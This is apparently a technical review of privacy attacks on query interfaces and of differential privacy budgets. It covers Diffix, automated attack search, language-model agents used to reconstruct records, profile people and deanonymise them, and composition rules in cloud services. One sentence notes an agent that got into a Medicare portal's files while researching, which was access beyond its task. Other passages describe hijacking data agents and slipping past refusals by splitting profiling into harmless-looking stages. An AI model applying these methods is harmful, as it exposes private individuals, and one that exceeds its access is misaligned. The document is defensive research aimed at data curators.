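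Gadotti and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of queries would not stop their attacks. It would still limit how many people an attacker could target. With 320 queries in total, the attack that needs fewer queries could reach about ten people, which may be enough to target one colleague but not the whole database.

Aircloak verified that Cohen and Nissim's attack had achieved the best possible score under the bounty rules. It later announced that only two teams had made successful attacks and that it had fixed both problems, partly by restricting the query language. Cohen and Nissim had not examined the fixes when they published.

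To stop the noise attack, Aircloak planned to remove conditions that had little effect on the result, with a patch due in late 2019. In slides for their talk, Gadotti and Rocher objected that this did not address the core vulnerability and might introduce a new one. The danger is probably that the decision to drop a condition depends on the data, so an attacker who can detect the decision learns something about the data. According to *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman carried out another successful attack in a second bounty round. The post criticises the design but praises the company's openness to scrutiny.

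These results describe earlier versions of Diffix, which has since changed several times. According to *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024), the latest version, Diffix-Elm, does not let analysts filter the people in a query by any condition. Every known attack on individual attributes relied on such filters. Much ordinary analysis also relies on them, and Stevanoski and colleagues judge that the restriction drastically reduces the system's general usefulness.

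### Searching for attacks automatically

Experts found the attacks on Diffix by analysing its noise. Such analysis can take months for a complicated system. Creţu and colleagues built QuerySnout to search for attacks without this analysis. It needs a copy of the interface's software, or an imitation of it, and data similar to the protected dataset. It does not use a language model.

QuerySnout treats an attack as a list of 100 counting queries and a rule for combining the answers. The attacker knows five facts about a target and wants to learn a sixth, which is either 0 or 1. For each of the six attributes, a query can require the target's value, exclude it or ignore the attribute, which gives 3⁶, or 729, possible queries. There are about 10¹³¹ possible lists of 100, far too many to try.

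To score a list of 100 queries, QuerySnout creates 3,000 practice datasets that include the target and sets the secret attribute at random in each one. It runs the queries on its own protected copy of every dataset. It trains a simple statistical model on 2,000 of the datasets to predict the secret from the answers, and tests the model on the other 1,000. Because the secret is random, guessing is right 50% of the time, and any higher accuracy must come from the interface's answers rather than from background knowledge, such as that older people are more likely to have a disease.

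The search begins with 100 random lists of queries. In each of up to 200 rounds, it keeps the best lists and makes altered copies of the more successful ones. One type of change duplicates a query and then alters it slightly, which can produce the pairs needed for differencing.

QueryCheetah, by Stevanoski and colleagues, improves one list of queries instead of 100. In each round it removes the query that contributes least to the prediction and adds a random one. It takes 25 times as many rounds, but each is 450 times faster, so the whole search is 18 times faster. The table shows how often each method correctly inferred the secret attribute through Diffix when the queries had the same simple form and the attacker had only similar data.

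| Dataset | Attack designed by experts | QuerySnout | QueryCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 76.3% | 77.8% | 80.3% |
| Census (US population survey) | 76.9% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Insurance (car insurance customers) | 73.0% | 80.1% | 82.8% |

The expert attack in the table is Gadotti and colleagues' method without the extra conditions, which require knowledge of the data to write. The full cloning attack was much more accurate on their datasets, so the automated searches do not show the most an attacker could achieve. Both programs mainly rediscovered differencing, and differencing queries accounted for about 98% of the accuracy of each program's attacks on the Adult dataset. The gains over the expert attack came from finding more useful pairs of queries and combining their answers better.

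QuerySnout also worked on an imitation of part of TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' system for census tables. It was correct about 85% of the time, compared with at most 78% for earlier attacks. If the attacker knew the whole dataset except for the target's secret, accuracy rose to between 97% and 99%. That assumption is extreme, but it is useful for testing what the interface leaks in the worst case.

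QuerySnout was still right 69.3% of the time against Diffix even when limited to ten queries. Creţu and colleagues also tested an interface that used Laplace noise and a fixed privacy budget. The best possible attack on it uses the whole budget on one count that only the target could match. This attack should succeed with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), which is about 70% at ε = 1 and 96% at ε = 5. QuerySnout reached 63–64% at ε = 1 and 94–95% at ε = 5. The differential privacy guarantee held in both cases, but at ε = 5 it was too weak to protect the target.

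QueryCheetah's speed let Stevanoski and colleagues test more of Diffix. They allowed ranges and lists of values in the queries, which raised accuracy on the Insurance dataset to 85.4%. When they added four of Diffix's later defences, the attacks found earlier became less accurate, but searching again with the defences in place recovered part of the loss. With the wider range of queries, the program was right about 76% of the time on the two census datasets and 84% on Insurance. Patches that block a known attack can therefore look more effective than they are unless the tester searches for new attacks afterwards.

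The QueryCheetah program was also adapted for membership inference. Half the practice datasets included the target's record, and the other half had someone else's in its place. With simple queries, QueryCheetah correctly determined whether the target's record was present 74–79% of the time. In the attribute attacks, accuracy varied by tens of percentage points from one person to another, so a satisfactory average could hide some people who were very exposed.

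Both programs search on the attacker's own copies of the interface. The curator of the real interface sees only the final list of up to 100 queries and none of the failed attempts, so they get little warning from the logs. The programs search only certain forms of query, so to attack an interface with a different query language, someone would have to write a new query generator and decide which features it should explore.

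## Language-model agents as the attacker

QuerySnout and QueryCheetah automate the search for an attack, but a person still has to write the query generator, obtain a copy of the interface and find practice data. A language-model agent could do much of that work. It could also choose each query based on earlier answers, run several sessions at once, and search the web for facts to combine with the answers. Researchers have tested versions of all these abilities, but mostly on targets other than private query interfaces.

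An attacker may try to misuse the curator's own data agent, which can refuse. The attacker can instead send the queries through a separate agent running on a model that rarely refuses. In that case the curator can rely only on the interface for protection.

### Asking a data agent to reconstruct records

Two of the six *hijack* techniques that Wang and colleagues tested use a company's data agent to infer protected records from permitted queries. In the user-directed version, the attacker sends the queries one at a time and combines the answers, for example in a differencing attack. In the agent-planned version, the attacker states a single goal, and the agent breaks it into permitted queries, runs them and combines the results.

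| System | User directs each query | Agent plans from one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source agents (range) | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| Databricks | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery | 12% | 12% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 32% | 4% |

Each rate comes from 25 test attacks, so the 4% on Databricks is a single success. Across both techniques, the attacks succeeded once in 50 attempts on Databricks and six times in 50 on BigQuery. Any unauthorised effect counts as a success, so a rate of 44% does not mean that the attacker recovered 44% of the records. The tests also do not measure how many records an attacker could recover with more queries.

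Planning does not seem to be the agent's main contribution, since agent-planned attacks did worse than user-directed ones with three of the four models. With those three, user-directed attacks succeeded in 19 of 75 tests and agent-planned attacks in 5 of 75. The same payloads ran on all three models, so the tests are not all independent, but the gap is large. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the two kinds of attack did about equally well.

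The model may refuse because a single stated goal makes the attacker's intention more obvious, or it may fail to find the right sequence of queries. The published rates do not separate these two explanations. The difference matters because an attacker with a separate agent can avoid refusals by choosing another model, but cannot so easily avoid poor planning. Better models are also more likely to fix poor planning than refusals.

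The ability to plan may give an agent only a limited advantage, because some of the strongest known attacks do not adapt their queries to earlier answers. Dinur and Nissim's attack chooses its random subsets in advance, and a finished QuerySnout attack is a fixed list of queries. For these attacks, an agent would mainly save the attacker the work of writing code and fitting the queries to a particular interface.

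### Running known attacks cheaply

The best evidence on saved labour comes from a different kind of target. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *AttackPilot*, built an agent that attacks machine-learning services without human help. The services classify images, for example by estimating the age of a face. The agent tries up to four attacks:

- membership inference, to find out whether an image was in the service's training data;
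- model stealing, to train a copy of the service from its answers;
- data reconstruction, to recreate training images;
- attribute inference, to learn something the service does not report, such as a person's gender.

A controller agent decides which attacks apply and starts a separate agent for each. Each of these agents picks practice data and a practice model, sets the parameters, runs a script and writes a report in plain language.

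Wu and colleagues tested the system on 20 target services, five times each. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it carried out all the applicable attacks in every run, taking an average of 17 minutes and $0.627 in tokens. Its accuracy was close to that of a human expert with a standard toolkit: 82.2% against the expert's 83.2% for membership inference, and 72.4% against 74.8% for attribute inference. The expert knew how the owners had trained each target but used the toolkit's default settings, so a determined expert would probably have done better.

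The $0.627 also leaves out the skill that went into building the system. Wu and colleagues supplied working attack scripts, datasets, models and step-by-step guidance for each decision. A general research agent with the same scripts and data, but without the guidance or the division into separate agents, completed only 26.3% of its runs. The expertise therefore moved from the user to the tool's builders, which is still a serious change for a curator because one expert can build a tool that many unskilled people then use.

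AttackPilot's workflow carries over to databases, but its attack scripts do not, because an image service returns probabilities for a picture the attacker submits, whereas a query interface returns totals about groups. AttackPilot trains practice models on similar data to learn what the target's answers reveal, much as QuerySnout uses practice datasets. An agent could plausibly choose the practice data, run QuerySnout and interpret the output using a similar number of tokens. Unlike AttackPilot, it would also need a copy of the interface's software or a good imitation.

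Wu and colleagues limited the agent to 3,000 queries for stealing a model and gave it a method for choosing the most informative ones. Compared with random choice, this raised the copy's accuracy from 34.8% to 42.0% on a dataset of celebrity faces, and by one to two percentage points on four other datasets. An attacker who chooses queries well learns more from the same number, so a cap on queries is a poor measure of what an attacker can learn.

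Newer models needed less help. Two older open models, Mixtral and Llama 3.1, often got stuck repeating one action, which made up an average of 89% of Mixtral's steps and 73% of Llama 3.1's. OpenAI's o3-mini completed all 20 cases and DeepSeek-V3 completed 18. All of these models are now well out of date, so an attacker could probably automate more today.

### Several agents at once

Running agents in parallel saves an attacker time. Dividing the work also made AttackPilot more reliable. Adding separate agents to the general research agent raised its completion rate from 26.3% to 78.0%, because each agent had less to keep in memory and one stuck attack did not block the rest. A group does not necessarily extract more data, though, and the groups in *SwarmLeak* did not. Parallel sessions matter more where the curator limits each account separately, because colluding accounts can then pool their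 answers.

A company's data may also be spread over several agents, each with its own table. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether an attacker could combine harmless-looking answers from such agents. In their example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another matches them to purchases, and a third has the insurance claims. Together the answers show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, which suggests that he is worried about his heart. No single agent has enough information to suggest this.

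Patil and colleagues wrote 119 scenarios, some in which the combined answer was sensitive and some in which it was harmless. The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, an open model, while the models behind the defending agents varied. They compared several defences. In the simplest, each defender reasons step by step about the request, knowing only its own table. In another, each defender estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to work out. In a third, the defenders share their records of past requests and vote, and a single vote against blocks the answer. The table shows the share of attacks that failed, followed by the share of harmless requests that succeeded.

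| Defending model | Simple reasoning | Estimating the questioner's knowledge | Shared records and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With simple reasoning, the attacker obtained sensitive information in about two-thirds of the cases against the first two models. Voting blocked most attacks without measurably reducing how often harmless requests succeeded, probably because each defender could see what the others had disclosed. Information about past requests did not help every model. With its own query history and a list of sensitive combinations, GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of attacks, but Qwen3-32B blocked only 29.8% with the same information.

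Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario to approximate the most that could leak under ideal planning, so the experiment does not test whether an agent can find the plan itself. The true maximum could be higher, because a stronger model than Qwen3-32B might combine the answers better. The attacker also looked up individual customers by number, which a private query interface does not allow. For a curator of such interfaces, the relevant case is one person who appears in several databases. Even if each interface stays within its own limit, the combined answers may reveal more about that person than any one limit permits.

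### Collecting outside facts

The attacks in the previous section assume that the attacker already knows a few facts about the target; QuerySnout, for example, assumes five. Agents with web access can now collect such facts quickly.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a person's name and main affiliation and compiles a profile from public web pages. In each round it writes search queries, scores the results, reads the promising pages and images, and adds, corrects or deletes facts in the profile. It then chooses its next searches to fill gaps in the profile. The first test covered 30 consenting computer scientists, and people checked every fact by hand. In a second test, 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds checked the facts about themselves.

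| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 (volunteers) | 67.8 | 92.3% | 6 minutes |

A profile cost less than $3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues also claim that a profile takes under ten minutes, but that figure comes from runs with other models. The agent found far more facts than the human experts, but the experts made no mistakes. At 93% accuracy, about seven of the agent's 96 facts would be wrong, and a query built on a wrong fact will select nobody or the wrong person. Computer scientists also have an unusually large public record. The volunteers are a better guide to other people, but there were only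 30 of them, and half of the study's participants were scholars.

Refusal was a weak defence here too. Chen and colleagues instructed the models to refuse privacy-invading tasks, then ran four stages of the profiling process separately. The only refusals came from GPT-4o, which refused 6.9% of the time at one stage. Each stage looks like ordinary text processing, such as scoring a search result for relevance.

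Other agents work in the opposite direction, from an anonymous profile to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers and asked an agent to find each person. The agent correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. It cost $1 to $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. These users had not tried to hide, so truly anonymous accounts would probably be harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues argue that agents mainly lower the cost of identifying people, because a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but might need hours.

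In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used off-the-shelf tools and a few plain-language requests to link six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published works. In some cases this was enough to identify the scientist. An agent may identify people even when there is no attacker. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent using Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing a harmless task. When the task was to identify someone, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 cases. Defences for anonymised text may also be weaker than they appear, because earlier tests of them used only models without web search (*AgentDoxx*, 2026).

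These studies tested web pages and text, not databases. Outside facts help an attacker only if the database also records them. Chen and colleagues found that achievements and online accounts were the most exposed kinds of information. A hospital database usually includes age, sex, postcode and dates of treatment, but not prizes or usernames. Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and sex could uniquely identify 87% of the US population. If the interface gives exact answers, an agent that finds these three facts about a patient can query a group with and without that patient and subtract one answer from the other, as in the salary example.

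### Why ability alone does not defeat differential privacy

A differentially private interface limits what this agent can learn, however capable it is. Suppose M is the interface, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one person's data, and g is whatever method the agent uses to turn the answers into a guess. For any set of guesses G, let g⁻¹(G) be the set of answers that lead the agent to a guess in G. This is simply one more set of possible outputs, so the definition of differential privacy already covers it:

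Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ G] = Pr[M(x) ∈ g⁻¹(G)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ g⁻¹(G)] = e^ε × Pr[g(M(x′)) ∈ G]

The argument makes no assumption about g, which could be a line of arithmetic, a language model or a computer with unlimited time. If the agent makes random choices, the same bound holds for each possible outcome of those choices, because the choices do not depend on the data.

The bound also holds when the agent plans adaptively. Suppose the agent sends a query with ε₁, sees the answer, and then chooses a second query with ε₂. For any particular pair of answers, the agent would choose the same second query whichever dataset was behind the interface, because it has seen the same first answer. One person's data can therefore change the probability of the first answer by a factor of at most e^ε₁, and of the second by at most e^ε₂. Together, they change the probability of the pair by a factor of at most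 e^(ε₁ + ε₂), provided the curator counts both queries.

Differential privacy limits how much query answers can change an attacker's odds, to a factor of at most e^ε, but the starting odds depend on outside facts. With a total ε of 1, an attacker who is 10% sure that a patient has a condition before querying can end at most 23% sure, and one who is 90% sure can end at most 96% sure. A web search could take the attacker from 10% to 90% without any queries, and the curator cannot prevent that.

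Against the Laplace interface with ε = 1, QuerySnout already came within six or seven percentage points of the bound on any attack, so a more capable agent could do at most that much better.

### The assumptions that a capable agent strains

The guarantee's assumptions are about the curator's system, and an agent can search for places where they fail.

The assumption most exposed to language-model agents is that the interface is the only route to the records. A person who gets a noisy answer may accept it, but an agent that has web access and can run code may look for another route, such as a forgotten test server. The agent that got into the Medicare portal's files was only researching public spending.

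The curator must also count every answer about a person against one total. Parallel sessions, several accounts and separate databases all make this harder.

Another assumption is that the curator has calculated the sensitivity correctly. Suppose a hospital publishes counts of visits but sets the noise as if each patient had made only one. A patient with 12 visits can change the count by 12, so a query that the hospital records as ε = 0.5 has ε = 6 for that patient. The error might never matter with a few human analysts, but an agent can try many unusual queries with little effort, and it could use outside facts to identify patients who have visited often. The same applies to faults in the code that adds the noise. This danger is plausible, but the studies above do not measure it.

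There appears to be no published test of a recent agent against a differentially private query interface. AttackPilot's targets did not use differential privacy, and QuerySnout is not a language-model agent. The nearest test is in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which reverses the usual roles. A user's agent releases noisy versions of private medical measurements to an outside service, which is the attacker. The noise satisfies a variant called metric differential privacy, which makes nearby values harder to tell apart than distant ones.

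If the agent adds fresh noise each time, the service can reduce its error by requesting the same measurement repeatedly. The average error of its best estimate fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16, a 3.5-fold improvement, where plain averaging would give a fourfold one. The service can also request values calculated from the measurements, such as body mass index from height and weight. For some common medical formulas, adding noise to these values separately can make a patient's measurements more than 100 times easier to distinguish than the stated epsilon implies.

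Anshumaan and colleagues avoid both problems by adding noise to each measurement once and calculating everything else from the noisy values. In their tests, further requests did not improve the attacker's estimate. This works for a handful of measurements about one user, but a curator who did the same for every record in a large database would be publishing a single sanitised dataset, with the loss of accuracy that query interfaces were meant to avoid. The tests used a statistical formula as the attacker, so they do not show whether an agent would discover the tactic of repeating requests without help.

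## Budgets that limit total privacy loss

One answer with a small epsilon reveals little about anyone, but an agent can collect hundreds of answers. Composition is the rule for adding up the privacy loss from these answers, and the curator checks the total against the privacy budget.

### Adding up the loss

Basic composition simply adds the epsilons of the k answers:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

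If an agent sends 100 queries at ε = 0.1, the total ε is 10. Each answer can change an attacker's odds by a factor of at most 1.11, but all 100 together can change them by up to about 22,000 times.

The total privacy loss can be lower when queries cover separate groups of people. The hospital manager's agent collected 22 counts to investigate readmissions, which would use a total epsilon of 11 at 0.5 each. But if each patient counts at most once per quarter, the six ward counts for a quarter form a single table with sensitivity 1, which uses only 0.5. The same is true of the four age bands. The 22 counts then amount to two totals, two ward tables and two age tables, which use 3 in all. The curator's code has to detect that the groups do not overlap, or it will deduct the full 11 from the budget.

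### Why the worst case is rare

Basic composition assumes that every answer reveals as much as possible. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a count is 40 or 39, and the true count is 40. At ε = 0.1, any answer of 40 or more multiplies the odds in favour of 40 by e^0.1, and any answer of 39 or less divides them by the same amount. The answer is 40 or more half the time and 39 or less about 45% of the time, so most of these changes cancel out. After 100 answers the odds have typically grown by a factor of e^0.5, with the exponent varying by about 1 either way. The odds would reach the basic composition bound of e^10 only if all 100 answers were 40 or more, which has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰.

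Advanced composition takes advantage of this cancelling. It gives a smaller total in exchange for a small probability, δ (delta), that the bound fails. The definition of differential privacy gains one term:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Delta has to be very small, because a program that published each patient's record with probability δ would now satisfy the definition. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.000001, it would have about a 1% chance of publishing at least one record.

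For k queries with the same ε, Dwork and Roth give the total as

ε_total = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

In the advanced composition bound, the first term allows for losses that exceed the average by chance, and it grows with the square root of the number of queries. The second term adds up the small average loss from each query. With 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, the terms are 5.26 and 1.05, so the total is about 6.3.

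| Queries at ε = 0.1 | Basic composition | Advanced composition, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 40 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

Basic and advanced composition both give valid bounds on total privacy loss, so the curator can use the smaller one. Advanced composition only helps when there are many queries, each with a small ε. At ε = 0.1 per query, it gives the smaller total from 35 queries upwards. At ε = 0.5, it does so only from 224 queries, when both totals are about 112, too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

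Composition also applies to the text an agent writes from private data. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) treats each token as a separate release and adds up the privacy losses, so if each token has ε = 0.1, a reply of 100 tokens has ε = 10. The paper shows that a token's ε is at most 2Δ/T, where Δ is the most that one record can change the model's score for any token, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random as it increases. The paper assumes a value for Δ, which would be hard to establish for a real model. If the agent instead gets a count through a private interface, only the query adds to the privacy loss, and the agent can write any amount of text about the count without adding more.

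### Agents that choose their epsilon as they go

Advanced composition lets an analyst choose each query after seeing earlier answers, but the analyst must fix the number of queries and their epsilons at the start. A data agent rarely fixes these in advance. It might count readmissions on each ward at ε = 0.05 and send a more precise query at 0.2 only if the rough figure looks high. Some systems are designed to choose epsilon during the analysis. In the utility-first approach, as Lahjouji and Colaco call it, the analyst states how accurate the answer must be, and the system uses the least privacy budget that achieves it.

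As the previous section showed, basic composition holds even when an agent chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the epsilons add up. If the interface refuses every query that would take the sum above a budget B, the total privacy loss cannot exceed B.

Advanced composition is harder to adapt to an agent that chooses when to stop, because its bound on privacy loss can fail. A bound that fails one time in a million at a stopping point fixed in advance fails more often at one the agent picks, since the agent can stop when the answers have been unusually revealing.

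Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, defined two tools for this setting:

- A privacy filter starts from a fixed budget and checks before each query whether answering it would exceed that budget.
- A privacy odometer has no fixed budget. It gives a running upper limit on the loss so far, which must hold at every moment at once.

"Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition" proves that filters can match advanced composition up to constant factors, but that any odometer must sometimes report a slightly larger loss. A filter suits a curator who wants a hard limit, while an odometer suits one who wants to report the loss so far to an ethics board without committing to a stopping point.

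The constants in those filters were large enough to make them impractical. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed this obstacle. Their filter lets the agent choose both the query and its epsilon each time, and it keeps answering as long as

√(2 × ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½ × Σε² ≤ B

where Σε² is the sum of the squares of all the epsilons so far, including the next query's. Suppose the agent sends 80 rough queries at 0.05 and then decides to send five sharper ones at 0.2. Basic composition gives a total of 5. Here Σε² is 0.4, so the filter gives about 3.5 with δ = 0.000001. For 100 queries at 0.1 it gives 5.8, less than the 6.3 above because it uses a tighter estimate of the average loss.

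Letting an agent adapt its queries therefore barely weakens the privacy guarantee that the curator can prove. But the filter must track every query, which is difficult when the queries come from many sessions and accounts.

### Whose queries count

Suppose 20 analysts use a hospital's interface. Each opens five sessions and sends ten queries per session at ε = 0.1. Under basic composition, these 1,000 queries have a total ε of 100. The table shows how much a limit at each level would reduce this total if the analysts pooled all their answers.

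| Limit | Worst-case total for one patient | How an agent can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per query | 100 | Send more queries |
| 1 per session | 100 | Open more sessions |
| 1 per analyst | 20 | Use more accounts |
| 1 for the dataset | 1 | Look for the same patient in another dataset |

Limits per query and per session do not cap total privacy loss. They can still be useful, because a per-query limit stops an analyst from getting an almost exact answer from a single query.

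A limit per analyst holds only if analysts do not combine their answers. Suppose 20 colluding accounts, each with a budget of 1, all request the same count, which is either 39 or 40. Each answer of 40 or more multiplies the odds in favour of 40 by e. If all 20 answers are that high, the odds grow by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, so the group can reach a total epsilon of 20. When the true count is 40, this happens about once in a million attempts. Even without such luck, the group can average its answers and tell 40 from 39 about 94% of the time, compared with 70% for one account.

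Analysts can exceed the limit without meaning to. If one publishes a table and another's agent reads it on the web, the second analyst gets information from queries charged to both budgets.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Goutzoulias and colleagues, 2025) examines a proposed web standard for measuring whether adverts lead to purchases. The browser keeps a separate privacy budget for each website that requests reports about the user. The paper found that the guarantee for each site holds only if sites do not adapt their requests to what other sites have learned. Domain names are also cheap, so one company can get many budgets by registering many sites. The standard therefore adds a second budget across all sites, which has to be much larger than the budget for one site so that it takes effect only during heavy use or an attack.

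It can also be unclear whose budget a query should use. In the advertising standard, an intermediary can request a report on an advertiser's behalf, count it against the advertiser's budget and keep a copy for its own purposes. A company that runs data agents for 20 clients could similarly see the answers to queries counted against all 20 clients' budgets.

Only a budget for the whole dataset limits what everyone together can learn, but sharing it leaves little for each analyst. If 20 analysts divide a budget of 1 equally, each gets 0.05, enough for one count with noise of standard deviation 28. If the budget isn't divided, one analyst's agent could use it all up. A curator could compromise by limiting each analyst to 1 and the whole dataset to 5, a limit most analysts would never notice.

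### What a monthly refresh does

Many curators restore the budget on a fixed schedule so that analysts can keep working. Analysts still have the earlier answers, so privacy loss adds up across periods. If the budget is 1 per month and a patient's record stays in the data for a year, the total for that patient is 12.

An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient has a condition can be at most 73% sure after one month, 95% after three and 99.999% after a year. Advanced composition does not tighten these bounds, because each month's epsilon is too large. An agent can save its notes and continue the same attack each time the budget refreshes, which would take a human attacker unusual patience.

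A refresh does no harm if it applies only to new data. The curator can give January's records a budget of 1 that never refreshes and open a new budget for February's. The browser standard similarly splits a user's history into periods such as weeks, each with its own budgets, and blocks further use of a period's data when its budget runs out. Privacy losses still add up for a patient with records in several months, so this arrangement is no better than an ordinary refresh for someone with a chronic illness who visits every month.

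The browser standard also reduces each user's budget only according to what that user's data contributed. In Tholoniat and colleagues' example, a query with ε = 0.5 uses ε = 0.3 of the budget for a week in which the user saw a relevant advert, because the purchase was worth only 60% of the maximum, and nothing for a week with no relevant adverts. Because the remaining budget depends on private data, the browser does not reveal when it has run out. It sends an empty report, which looks the same as any other report once encrypted.

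### Reusing stored answers

Storing noisy answers and reusing them hinders averaging, and it is also the easiest way to save budget. Returning a stored answer uses no additional epsilon, because the curator does not go back to the data. If an agent requests the same count 12 times at ε = 0.5, the total epsilon used is 0.5 instead of 6. Liu and colleagues found that agents repeat much of their work, so the savings could be large.

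Stored answers also weaken collusion if all accounts share them. Twenty accounts that request the same count get the same number, so together they learn no more than one account would. To learn more, they would have to send different queries, which uses up a dataset-wide budget faster.

Reusing answers has drawbacks. If the noise added 6 to a count, everyone sees that wrong count until the curator uses more of the privacy budget to compute a new one. When new patients arrive, the curator must choose between giving an out-of-date answer and using more of the budget. The code must also recognise when two differently worded queries are the same, or an agent will use budget twice for the same answer without noticing.

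The agent or the interface can also calculate percentages, differences or totals from stored noisy answers without using more budget. Anshumaan and colleagues rely on this in RootGuard, which adds noise to a user's medical measurements only once.

The RootGuard evaluation used eight medical formulas that each take two to four measurements. One, FIB-4, estimates the risk of liver scarring from age, platelet count and two enzyme levels. The comparison system added fresh noise to every value it sent, with ε = 0.1 each time. RootGuard had the same total budget, 0.62 on average, but divided it among the original measurements.

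| Method | Error in the medical score |
|---|---|
| Fresh noise for every release | 20.3% |
| Noise once, budget divided equally | 11.4% |
| Noise once, more budget for measurements that affect the score most | 7.8% |

The comparison system did worse because it spent most of its budget on the service's earlier requests and had only 0.1 left for the final score. RootGuard also put fewer patients in the wrong risk category, scoring 7.0% on a measure of category errors, against 15.7% for the comparison system. The ranking held when a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, handled 21,600 sessions.

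RootGuard's advantage depends on how many requests the agent expects. With a smaller total budget, enough for about one request per measurement before the final score, RootGuard's error was 13.6%, compared with 20.5% for fresh noise. RootGuard divides the budget before the conversation starts, so if the service sends fewer requests than expected, it will have received more precise values than it needed.

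These percentages do not carry over to a hospital's query interface. RootGuard protects one user's own values and uses metric differential privacy, whose guarantee weakens as two values get further apart. The tests divided each measurement's range into about 1,000 steps and applied ε = 0.1 to a single step. Two values a tenth of the range apart are therefore about 100 steps apart, and the probability of a given output can differ between them by a factor of up to about e^10. This is a much weaker guarantee than ε = 0.1 gives for a count of patients.

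The hospital could apply the same method by publishing one noisy table of readmissions by quarter, ward and age band, with 48 cells (2 × 6 × 4), and letting agents compute their answers from it. At ε = 0.5 per quarter, the table uses 1 in total, compared with 3 for the manager's separate queries. Each cell has the usual standard deviation of 2.8, but a quarterly total sums 24 cells, which raises its standard deviation to about 14. That would hide the rise from 31 to 40 that the manager wanted to examine. The curator would do better to spend part of the budget on measuring the totals directly, much as RootGuard gives more to the measurements that matter most. Either way, agents can use the table only for questions the curator anticipated.

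### What deployed services enforce

Three large cloud companies sell interfaces with differential privacy budgets. Their documentation shows that the epsilons used in practice are much larger than those in textbook examples. In each case, the data owner chooses the settings.

| | AWS Clean Rooms | Snowflake | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The user named in one identifier column | An entity, such as a person | Whoever one column of the view identifies |
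| What the budget covers | All protected tables in one collaboration | One named budget in a policy, tallied separately for each outside account | All queries on one view |
| Budget | Epsilon from 1 to 20 | 233 by default | Set by the owner |
| Limit on each answer | Noise that hides 10 to 100 users | 0.5 per aggregate by default | Set by the owner |
| Refresh | Monthly, if the owner selects it | Weekly by default | Never |
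| At the limit | No more queries until the owner raises the budget or it refreshes | Queries fail until the budget resets | The service rejects the query |

AWS Clean Rooms lets companies analyse their combined data without showing each other the records. According to AWS's *Differential privacy policy*, one budget covers every protected table in a collaboration because the same person may appear in several of them. AWS also tells customers to assume that the person running queries and the other data providers are colluding to extract individuals' data.

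*DifferentialPrivacyTemplateParametersInput* gives AWS's permitted range of epsilon, and AWS is the only one of the three services with a low maximum. But a budget of 20 that refreshes monthly adds up to 240 over a year. AWS warns that refreshing allows arbitrary amounts of information to leak about rows that analysts query repeatedly, and advises against refreshing in that case. The owner can raise the budget at any time but cannot lower it once querying has begun.

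AWS also limits the number of rows per user in each query and randomly samples the rows of anyone who has more, according to its *Configuring differential privacy policy (optional)*. This avoids the sensitivity error in the earlier example of the patient with 12 visits.

Since October 2025, owners have also been able to limit how many times others can analyse a table, per day, week or month or over its lifetime, using what AWS (2025) calls data access budgets. A lifetime limit bounds the total privacy loss if every query also has a maximum epsilon, since the total cannot exceed the product of the two. A limit on the number of queries alone does not restrict how much each one reveals.

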